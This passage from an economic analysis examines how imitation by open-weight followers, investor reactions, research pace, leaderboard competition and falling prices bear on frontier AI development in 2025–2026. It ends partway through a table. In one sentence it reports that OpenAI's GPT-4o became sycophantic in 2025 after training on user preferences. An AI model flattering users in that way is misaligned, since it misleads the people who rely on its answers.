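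2. The extra profit from it lasts only as long as the lead.
3. Imitation shortens the lead.
4. Developers therefore invest less in the next model.

Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $2 billion a month more than it would if rivals had an equally good one. The developer breaks even if its lead lasts five months. A nine-month lead earns an extra $18 billion, which is $8 billion more than the development cost, while a three-month lead earns an extra $6 billion, which is $4 billion less than that cost.

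Leading is expensive, but it can still be profitable if revenue is high enough. Goldstein and Salib cite speculation that GPT-5 cost $1 billion to train. They compare this with about $5 billion a year to serve OpenAI's users and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025. On those figures, OpenAI could easily recover the training cost, but the figures include only one training run. Goldstein and Salib concede in a footnote that leading developers lose a lot of money, which they attribute mostly to research, development and growth. Developers would cut this research spending if imitation made it unprofitable.

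The claim that a leader's profit ends with its lead is weaker. Taboga points out that most customers buy a service rather than a set of weights. The service includes tools, connections to a company's own data, enough chips to answer quickly, and a contract with a provider the customer can hold responsible. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing K3 because it lacked the capacity to meet demand. Customers who have built their work around one model must also spend time and money to switch.

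Data from OpenRouter partly support this. Between May and September 2025, closed models processed about 80 per cent of its tokens, although they cost about eight times as much as open models, which achieved about 90 per cent of their performance. By July 2026, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed only 23 per cent of the tokens. Followers had taken most of the growth, but these leaders' weekly volume had still risen nearly fortyfold since January 2025, from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion.

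The developer recovers more of its $10 billion if some of the extra profit outlasts the lead. In the three-month case, earning an extra $500 million a month for another eight months would let it recover the full amount.

Some customers will also pay much more for the best model. An investor told Axios that open models may eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' queries, leaving 5 per cent to OpenAI or Anthropic. If the best model costs 20 times as much per query, that 5 per cent would bring in slightly more than all the rest. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said that routine tasks can cost up to 50 times less on cheaper models. Paying more makes sense when a failure would cost much more than the tokens, as it can in a long programming job. According to Interconnects, the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible while open models take over older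 ones. A leader that keeps improving can therefore lose its old uses to imitators and still profit from new ones.

Imitation shortens the lead, but another leading company often ends it before open-weight followers do. The three American leaders overtook each other within weeks in the autumn of 2026, so none of them would have had a nine-month lead over the other two even without open-weight models.

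Open models threaten a different part of the reward, the ability to charge well above cost. Three closed developers with equally good models may all keep prices that high if customers have no other options. This becomes harder once an open model is just as good, because many hosts can offer it. So far, Moonshot has not charged very low prices for its best models. It launched K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

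Even if imitation reduces the profit from a new model, investment may not fall, because a developer with a short lead also loses more by stopping. Suppose the developer in the example has existing customers who will stay as long as its model is at least as good as its rivals'. It keeps them all year if it builds the new model, but if it stops, it loses them when rivals overtake its old one. That takes nine months if imitation is slow and three if it is fast. The table shows how much better off the developer is after a year by building the new model rather than stopping.

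| Monthly profit from existing customers | Nine-month lead | Three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$8 billion | −$4 billion |
| $1 billion | +$11 billion | +$5 billion |
| $3 billion | +$17 billion | +$23 billion |

If the developer has $1 billion a month in existing profit to protect, the new model is worth building even if its lead lasts only three months. If it has $3 billion a month to protect, fast imitation makes it more willing to invest. The turning point is $2 billion, where the profit at risk equals the extra profit from the new model. But if the developer had to build a $10 billion model every three months to stay ahead, it would spend $40 billion a year. With $1 billion a month from existing customers and an extra $2 billion a month from the new models, it would earn only $36 billion a year, so it would do better to stop.

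A newcomer has no existing customers to protect, so only the top row applies to it. Cheap imitation may therefore discourage new companies from trying to reach the frontier while established leaders keep spending.

### The opposite worry: one firm takes the market

Others worry that the leaders will be too secure. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has the features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Goldstein and Salib also count the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who wrote *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), among those who warn of concentration.

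One part of the argument is that training a model is expensive, while answering one more request is cheap. If training costs $1 billion and serving the whole market costs $5 billion, one firm can do it all for $6 billion, but two firms that each train a model need $7 billion between them. The other part is that a popular model gives its developer more data from users, which improves the model and attracts more users, until nobody can catch up.

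Goldstein and Salib respond to the argument about costs by pointing to fast following, in which a second firm trains an equally good model a little later for much less. If the first firm spends $6 billion and the second $100 million, the two together spend less than 2 per cent more than the first would alone. Goldstein and Salib also argue that products differ, so a customer might pay for Claude to write code and for ChatGPT to do mathematics. By their definition, though, AI would still be a natural monopoly in the cost example, because one firm is still slightly cheaper than two. Their evidence better supports the weaker conclusion that a single firm's cost advantage is too small to keep others out.

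On data, they argue that developers now improve models mainly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where user data are almost irrelevant. Too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as when OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic in 2025. This argument has since become less secure. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by using reinforcement learning directly on user feedback, which a follower with few users could not easily copy.

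The record since 2023 favours Goldstein and Salib, because OpenAI has lost much of its market share and several rivals have grown large. They point out that the analyses they criticise predate reasoning models and DeepSeek's success. They leave aside chips and cloud computing, which are much more concentrated.

They also argue that some market power may be useful. About four companies work at the frontier, and each may earn unusually high profits from a new model until followers catch up. This rewards research while keeping pressure on each company to continue it, so they think today's concentration "might be near-optimal". They cite work by Aghion and Howitt but do not estimate the developers' profits or the best level of concentration. The inverted U between competition and innovation found in British industry does not establish what level would be best for AI.

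In one of their scenarios for 2045, four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue, but competition has cut profit margins to about 1 per cent, leaving each company with $100 billion in annual profit. Society gains enormously, but the companies' investors get poor returns. Investors who expected this outcome would have had little reason to fund the research that leads to it. Fast imitation can prevent a monopoly and still leave too small a reward for leading, so the evidence against a natural monopoly does not refute the argument that imitation discourages investment.

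### How much a leader chooses to reveal

A developer has some control over how easily rivals can benefit from its work. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study this choice in a two-period mathematical model. An established developer sets a licence fee and decides how much information and how many tools to publish. A second company, the deployer, adapts the developer's AI model into a product for users. In the second period, a rival developer offers another AI model, and the deployer chooses between the two models.

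Greater openness makes the first developer's AI model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer uses it more. But the deployer can reuse some of what the developer publishes to adapt the rival's model. The deployer also learns from experience how to get good results from the model it already uses, which gives it a reason to keep using it. The developer's best strategy depends on how strong this learning is.

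| Learning | Licence fee | Openness | What the deployer does later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ("Harvest") | High | Full | Switches to the rival |
| Stronger ("Defend") | High | Restricted | Stays |
| Strongest ("Dominate") | Low | Greater, but still partial | Stays |

When learning is weak, keeping the deployer would cost the developer too much, so the developer earns what it can before the deployer leaves. When learning is stronger, the developer publishes less to keep switching expensive. When learning is strongest, the developer publishes more but charges a low fee, which encourages the deployer to use the AI model heavily, and the experience the deployer gains keeps it from switching.

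A law that requires full openness can therefore backfire. A developer that would have charged a low fee to build loyalty can no longer keep the deployer, so it raises the fee to take its profit at once. The deployer may then adapt the AI model less, despite having more information. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss to society exceeds the later gain from easier switching. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience is also useful with other AI models.

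A small subsidy for using AI can benefit both developers, the deployer and consumers. But it can have similar side effects, leading a developer that was charging a low fee to raise it by more than the subsidy and to publish less. If one of the developers merges with the deployer, society gains when learning is strong but may lose when it is weak, because the merged firm gives up the chance to use a rival developer that suits it better.

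A developer can publish a lot and still keep its customers if their experience with its products ties them to it. But Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying AI models fixed, so they can show how openness affects the work of adapting AI to particular uses, but not whether it makes anyone spend less on building a better model.

### How investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

If cheap imitation destroys the reward for leading, investors should value the leaders less when a strong imitator appears. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared how share prices moved after the releases of R1 and K3, using the change in closing prices from 24 to 27 January 2025 for R1 and from 15 to 17 July 2026 for K3. R1 had come out on 20 January, but the market reacted only after outside analyses and data on its popularity had circulated.

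| | After DeepSeek R1 | After Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | not available | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | not available | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
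| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not available | −35.1% |

The broad indexes fell by almost the same amount both times, but the largest losses were at different companies. In January 2025, chip companies lost the most. R1 seemed to show that developers could train and run excellent models with far fewer chips than investors had assumed. In July 2026, other Chinese AI developers lost the most. Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 overtook it. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop open models but have large businesses elsewhere, lost only about 1 per cent.

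Taboga concludes that open-weight models move profits between companies more than they eliminate them. The figures fit that conclusion, and they suggest that investors saw K3 as a greater threat to other followers than to OpenAI or Anthropic. But the figures cannot establish this, because he did not try to separate the effect of the releases from that of other news. Companies were reporting earnings in both windows, and the second also included a broader fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Such news could have made the reaction to the releases look larger or smaller than it was. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures also come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where trading may be thin.

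Neither episode was a clean test of cheap imitation either. K3 was only 29 per cent cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol to run through Artificial Analysis' full set of tests, and it was about half as fast. R1 was very cheap, at $2.19 per million output tokens against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, but the study has no market price for OpenAI or Anthropic as companies at that time.

Spending on chips rose after R1. Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same period a year later, by Taboga's figures. Cheaper models increased the use of AI, and newer kinds of work took more tokens per task. This is strong evidence against investors' fear that R1 would reduce total demand for chips. It is weaker evidence about research at the frontier, because customers buy Nvidia's chips to run models as well as to develop them, and spending might have grown even faster if leaders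 had expected to stay ahead for longer.

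## Whether competition has made the best models improve faster

Spending on chips kept rising after R1's release, but developers still have to turn that money into better models. Rivals can make this easier or harder, and often do both at once.

### How rivals could speed up research

Competition has its most visible effect on release dates. A developer that fears being overtaken may release a finished model sooner, as Altman promised to do after R1. This gives the public a one-time gain. Suppose ability doubles every four months inside the companies, and over one year they cut the delay between finishing a model and releasing it from six months to three. The public then sees 15 months of progress in 12, which is 3.75 doublings instead of 3, so ability seems to double every 3.2 months. Research has not sped up, and once the delay stops shrinking, the apparent pace returns to a doubling every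 four months.

Rivalry can also lead developers to invest more. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the effect with a simple formula: progress in algorithms is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for experiments. If a developer responds to a rival by doubling its experimental computing power but not its staff, its algorithms improve 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast. Doubling both doubles the speed. The exponents are rough assumptions, but they illustrate why adding chips alone gives diminishing returns.

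Finally, open releases spread ideas between competitors. DeepSeekMath, a paper DeepSeek published in early 2024, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that takes less computing power. The usual method, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, trains a second model to estimate how well an answer is likely to do. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average reward from several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that beat the average more likely. DeepSeek used GRPO for R1, Alibaba used it for Qwen3, and Nvidia used it for its largest Llama-Nemotron model.

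DeepSeek introduced another idea that spread, multi-head latent attention, in its May 2024 paper on its V2 model. A language model stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. With long documents, these results take up much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek compressed them, making them 93 per cent smaller than in its previous large model. Moonshot adopted the design for Kimi K2 the following year.

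All of these borrowers publish their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less about how they train their best models, so outsiders cannot tell whether they use either idea. OpenAI also released its first reasoning model four months before DeepSeek's R1. The documented borrowing is therefore better evidence that open releases help followers keep up than that they make leaders move faster.

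### How rivals could slow it down

Competition divides researchers and chips among companies. By Tadepalli's formula, a company with half the labour and half the computing power makes half as much progress. Two such companies can together match one company with all the resources if they share everything and never repeat each other's work. If they work in secret and discover the same things, the frontier advances half as fast. Real developers are somewhere between these extremes, so competition speeds up the frontier only if the money and variety of ideas it adds outweigh the duplicated work.

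Secrecy makes duplication more likely. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but kept the right to redact, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, its secrecy slows those developers down.

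Developers sometimes share information with rivals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published a record of how well its models predict text in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, although he acknowledged that it gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Twelve days later, his counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), responded with Anthropic's own record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both wanted to help developers agree on limits to the pace of AI. A rival can learn from the records how good the models are, but not how to build them.

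Price competition may also shift effort from making models more capable to making them cheaper. An engineer who spends a month shrinking an existing model has less time to work on the next one. But the two goals overlap. Reinforcement learning requires a model to produce enormous numbers of practice answers, so a design that needs less computation per answer is cheaper to run and also lets a developer do more training on the same chips.

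### Whether chip controls made Chinese developers more efficient

Many people argue that American export controls, which were meant to hold Chinese developers back, pushed them to invent more efficient methods. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower connections to other chips, and sold it in China until the government tightened the rules a year later.

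DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. According to its technical report, it reserved part of each chip for managing communication with the others and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. The first measure addressed the slower communication between chips that resulted from the export rules, so the rules almost certainly influenced the design.

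It is much less clear that the controls increased total progress. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, including ideas for saving chips. By Tadepalli's formula, halving a developer's experimental computing power cuts its progress by 27 per cent, and its researchers would have to become 76 per cent more productive to make up the loss. The controls could easily have redirected researchers' work towards efficiency without making them that much more productive. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

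American developers have also become far more efficient without facing such controls. Kaplan writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in ability. He also writes that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, often fewer than outsiders had estimated. Chips are expensive and scarce for everyone, so even companies that can buy the best ones benefit from efficiency. When a Chinese company publishes a method, American developers can also apply it to a much larger stock of chips.

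### How fast the best models are improving

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. Most of the tasks involve software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. METR (2026) found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 in an earlier version of its data. The pace seems to have roughly doubled, although the sets of tasks differ and METR warns that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

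METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact, even when few people tried a task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for the uncertainty in these times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons, however, could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

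Each doubling of the task length AI can handle may also not represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time people need to complete it. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every available measure has this problem, because none has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. A curve that bends upwards could therefore result from the scale used, even if the models are not improving faster.

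OpenAI's measurements of its own models provide a different kind of evidence. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used the formula above, a year of progress at the old rate raised the probability of the right token by about 2 per cent, and a year at the new rate would raise it by about 17 per cent.

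The sample of code was small, and the factor of seven depends on how one draws the lines. METR now gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The same report notes that two broad indexes of ability, from Epoch AI and METR, have no matching break in early 2026. Earlier, by contrast, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Most of that improvement came from reasoning and later stages of training, which pretraining loss does not measure.

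New models also came out very often in autumn 2026, with Google releasing Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon within about seven weeks. Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on Artificial Analysis' index, but Neon scored only one point higher than Carbon. The number of releases is therefore a poor measure of progress. A company can split one large improvement into three releases, and competition gives it a reason to, because each release may briefly return it to first place.

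### Other explanations for the faster pace

Developers have far more computing power than they used to, and they may also have learned to use it better. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a mundane explanation for the break in OpenAI's loss. In this explanation, OpenAI struggled for two years to train larger base models and solved those problems around March 2026. It then applied two years of accumulated research all at once and used computing power it had been unable to use before. The steep line would therefore reflect a period of catching up, which would end once OpenAI had used its backlog. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but the explanation requires no change in the underlying pace of research.

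Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributed much of AI's recent improvement to training methods that get more ability from the same or even less computing power, according to the Taiwanese newspaper report *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026). Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments.

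AI now does some of that research. Anthropic estimates, from ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. METR concluded that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

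Doubling overall progress in this way takes a large increase in research labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats ability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms originally contributed 60 per cent of the growth and compute 40 per cent, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2.7 times as fast for the total to double. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, and the supply of experiments does not change, labour must rise by the square of 2.7, or about sevenfold. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold boost.

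Tadepalli thinks this overstates AI's contribution. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Once he includes the extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80 per cent to less than half.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised a different objection in November 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, in which case AI researchers need not have caused the change.

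Developers may have bought more chips, looked harder for better algorithms or handed more research to AI because they feared losing to competitors. But they might have done all three without competitors, because the technology had become good enough to make the effort worthwhile. We can't tell these motives apart by measuring how fast the models improved.

Timing does not settle the question either. By Du's estimates, market concentration fell fastest in 2023, when OpenAI's loss was barely improving, and had almost stopped falling by early 2026, when the loss began to drop quickly. We would expect the opposite if new competitors promptly sped up the leader. But research responds to competition with a delay, and market shares can hold steady even while the leaders keep overtaking each other.

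OpenAI and Anthropic sold to many of the same customers and faced the same Chinese followers, yet progress at the two companies sped up more than a year apart. A general rise in competition cannot explain that gap by itself. Each company's own technical progress probably mattered a lot, although pressure from OpenAI may well have encouraged Anthropic to adopt reasoning methods. A more convincing test would need an event that exposed one developer to new rivals but not another. The releases of R1 and K3 don't provide that test because they affected all the leading developers at once.

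### Competition on leaderboards

Some evidence exists on how individual developers respond to being behind. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) combines a mathematical model of competition with data on hundreds of AI models. In the mathematical model, each developer divides its investment among several skills, such as coding and creative writing. Its payoff is its average chance of beating a rival in a head-to-head comparison, where some skills count more than others, minus the cost of its investment.

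If every developer turns investment into ability in the same way, they can all end up with the same mix of skills. If they are good at different things, they can specialise instead. In one of Raman and colleagues' examples, two developers compete on two equally important skills, and each is four times as productive at a different one. A little more investment in its strong skill earns a developer exactly what it costs, while the same investment in its weak skill earns only half its cost, so each invests only in its strong skill. Each then wins two thirds of comparisons on its strong skill and one third on its weak one, or half overall.

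Each developer would also have won half if neither had invested. Competition has cost them money without improving either one's position, but unlike duplicated work in a patent race, their spending has given users two better models.

Raman and colleagues tracked ratings on LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. The ratings ran from March 2024 to September 2026 and covered 422 models from 59 organisations, and the analysis focused on eight categories. Developers improved more in categories where they had been further behind. When a developer's gap to its best rival in a category was 10 points larger, its next release gained 4.8 points more in that category. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to test.

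Models' ratings have also moved closer together overall. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first-ranked and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53 per cent, and the gap between the first and fiftieth shrank by 66 per cent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64 per cent of votes between them, so users would often prefer the lower-rated model's answer.

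The developers kept different strengths and weaknesses. After adjusting for each company's overall strength and each category's difficulty, Raman and colleagues found that 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category were above expectation in every quarter or below it in every quarter. Cohere's models, for example, were always relatively good at creative writing. Google's and Meta's were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations but weaker in coding and mathematics. Specialisation grew at first, then declined but did not disappear.

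This is good evidence that followers fix their weaknesses, but weak evidence that competition is the reason. Raman and colleagues make no causal claim. When they separated a developer's own weakness in a category from the strength of its best rival, the developer's weakness mattered more. A company with no rivals might also work first on whatever its model did worst, because improvement is easiest there.

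The ratings also don't measure how fast the best models improve. The predicted votes depend only on the differences between models' ratings, so adding 200 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged. A narrowing gap between the leader and its followers could mean that the followers sped up, that the leader slowed down, or that voters find it harder to tell very good answers apart.

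### Whether better scores mean progress toward AGI

Leaderboards give developers a common target. In Raman and colleagues' model, giving a skill more weight makes it more profitable to improve. Competition can therefore produce rapid progress on the skills people measure, while unmeasured skills get less attention.

The measured gains are uneven. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all of which concentrate on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning. In its update, METR also tested models on work that calls for judgment. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains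 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AGI as defined here requires competence at most intellectual work, much of which can't be checked automatically.

Narrow progress may still bring AGI closer. AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments with measurable results, so a model that excels at those can help build a successor with broader abilities. How much it can help depends on its judgment, including how well it can tell which experiments are worth running. If models stay weak at that, people will keep setting the direction of research, and competition on coding benchmarks will produce less general progress than one would expect from the scores.

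### How much time a change in pace would save

Suppose public models can now complete 27-hour tasks half the time. Reaching 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person, would take log₂(2,000/27) ≈ 6.2 doublings. The table shows how long that would take if the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, and at the longer doubling times that weaker competition might cause.

| Increase in doubling time | Doubling time | Time to 2,000 hours | Delay |
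|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 22 months | none |
| 5% | 3.8 months | 23 months | 1 month |
| 10% | 4.0 months | 25 months | 2 months |
| 25% | 4.5 months | 28 months | 6 months |
| 100% | 7.2 months | 45 months | 22 months |

Counting from November 2026, a 25 per cent longer doubling time would move the date from about September 2028 to about March 2029. Nobody knows which row best describes the effect of competition, or whether weaker competition would lengthen the doubling time at all. An effect as small as the 4.2 per cent that Goettler and Gordon estimated for AMD and Intel would change the date by only about a month, and in their model the company without a rival improved faster.

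The pace may not stay constant either. If AI speeds up AI research and each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, models would reach 2,000 hours in about 17 months, and starting with a 25 per cent longer doubling time would delay that by about four months instead of six. Tasks that take a year might also prove much harder than the trend implies, and a model that completed half of them would not necessarily be AGI. The starting point is also uncertain, since today's true horizon could be 2.3 times higher or lower than 27 hours, according to ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error of that size would move the date more than four months earlier or later, nearly as much as a 25 per cent change in pace would.

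## How far AI prices have fallen, and how much of the fall is due to competition

Prices are easier to observe than the pace of research, because developers publish what they charge per token. But list prices alone don't show how much cheaper AI has become, because a 2026 model can do far more with a token than a 2023 model could. Economists therefore estimate quality-adjusted prices, which hold the level of ability fixed. Recent estimates all show these prices falling, at rates from 7 per cent to more than 90 per cent a year.

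### Why the estimates differ

Suppose that in January one model scores 60 on a test and costs $4 per million tokens, while another scores 80 and costs $16. In December both still cost the same, but a new model also scores 80 and costs $1. Three reasonable methods give three answers:

- Following each model's own price shows no fall, because neither old model became cheaper.
- Following the cheapest way to score 80 shows a fall from $16 to $1, or 94 per cent.
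- Averaging all the models that score 80 shows a fall from $16 to $4, or 75 per cent. (The average here is the geometric mean, the square root of 16 × 1.)

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. According to a summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), an OpenAI reasoning model in January 2025 could correctly answer 75 per cent of a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

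Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the price of AI as capable as 2023's best models had fallen about a thousandfold by December 2025. This is almost the same rate as 13-fold a year. A price that falls 13-fold a year falls a thousandfold in 2.7 years, which is about the time from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of their data.

The OECD's index for language models fell much more slowly, by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 51 per cent a year. The index covers models of all qualities, including many that are not the cheapest of their kind. It also uses prices per token, whereas Roodman used the cost of answering a question. But that difference cannot explain the slower fall, because newer models tend to use more tokens per question.

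Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared methods on a single set of data, with 21,024 list prices and an ability score for each model based on its results across many benchmarks. His main index comes from a regression:

log(price) = constant + β × ability + month effect

The month effects measure how the typical price of a given ability changes. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. Over the same months, an index that tracked each model's own price fell by only 7 per cent a year. The average list price of models on sale rose slightly, so the whole quality-adjusted fall came from developers selling better models at similar prices.

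| What the estimate follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score | 2023 to 2026 | 92% (13-fold) |
| Price of 2023's best level of ability | 2023 to late 2025 | about 92% (12-fold) |
| Index across language models of all qualities | January 2024 to April 2026 | about 51% |
| Typical price at a given ability | January 2025 to July 2026 | about 40% |
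| Each model's own price | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% |

The measured rate of decline depends on the level of ability as well as the method. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. In Zhu's data, the price of the cheapest model above the median ability of January 2025 fell by only 37 per cent a year. Many models had already passed that level when his data began, so the steepest part of the fall was probably over. An older Epoch AI analysis found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. The 13-fold figure is therefore an average for abilities that models had only recently reached, and customers have saved much less on work that an old, cheap model could already do.

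All of these figures also depend on benchmarks. Zhu tested this by removing six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into models' training data. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but with one way of handling measurement error, the estimated annual fall in price shrank from 59 per cent to 32 per cent. Estimates of price at constant ability depend on how much better one model is than another, and benchmarks measure that less reliably than they measure which model is better.

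### Cost and markup

A price equals the cost of serving the customer multiplied by the ratio of price to cost. If a developer charges $10 for something that costs $4 to serve, the ratio is 2.5. Suppose the cost then falls to $1.60 and the price to $2, so that the ratio is 1.25. The price has fallen fivefold because the cost fell 2.5-fold and the ratio halved. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition:

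ln 5 = ln 2.5 + ln 2, or 1.61 = 0.92 + 0.69

Lower cost accounts for 0.92/1.61, or 57 per cent, of the fall, and a lower markup for the other 43 per cent.

In dollars, unlike in logarithms, the share of the price fall due to lower cost depends on whether the cost or the markup falls first. If the cost falls first, it takes the price from $10 to $4, which is 75 per cent of the total $8 fall. If the markup falls first, it takes the price from $10 to $5, and the lower cost then accounts for only $3 of the $8, or 37.5 per cent.

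The part of a price fall that comes from a lower markup can be very different from the part due to competition. In the earlier example of a falling unit cost, firms in perfect competition cut their price by $8 and a monopolist by only $4. The competing firms' markup is zero throughout, so splitting their price cut into cost and markup attributes all $8 to cost, even though competition made the cut twice as large. Competition can also be why engineers worked on cutting costs.

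Markups can also shrink for reasons other than competition. A company with patient investors may sell below cost to gain customers or collect data. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies make large losses, so part of the measured fall may be a subsidy from investors. If so, some of the fall could reverse when investors stop covering the losses. Competition may be one reason for the subsidy, but subsidized prices are less likely to last than price cuts that come from better engineering.

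### Using open models to estimate cost

Developers rarely publish what it costs to serve a model, so researchers have to infer it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the prices of open-weight models as an estimate, because competition among hosts keeps those prices close to cost. If prices fell faster among all models than among open-weight ones, the difference may come from closed developers' shrinking markups.

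Gundlach and colleagues calculated what it cost to run models on several benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They concentrated on models that offered a better score or a lower price than anything before them. They took the fall in hardware costs, 30 per cent a year, from another study, and attributed the rest of the open models' price fall to better algorithms. Applying the logarithmic split to their results gives these shares:

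| | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual price fall, all models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
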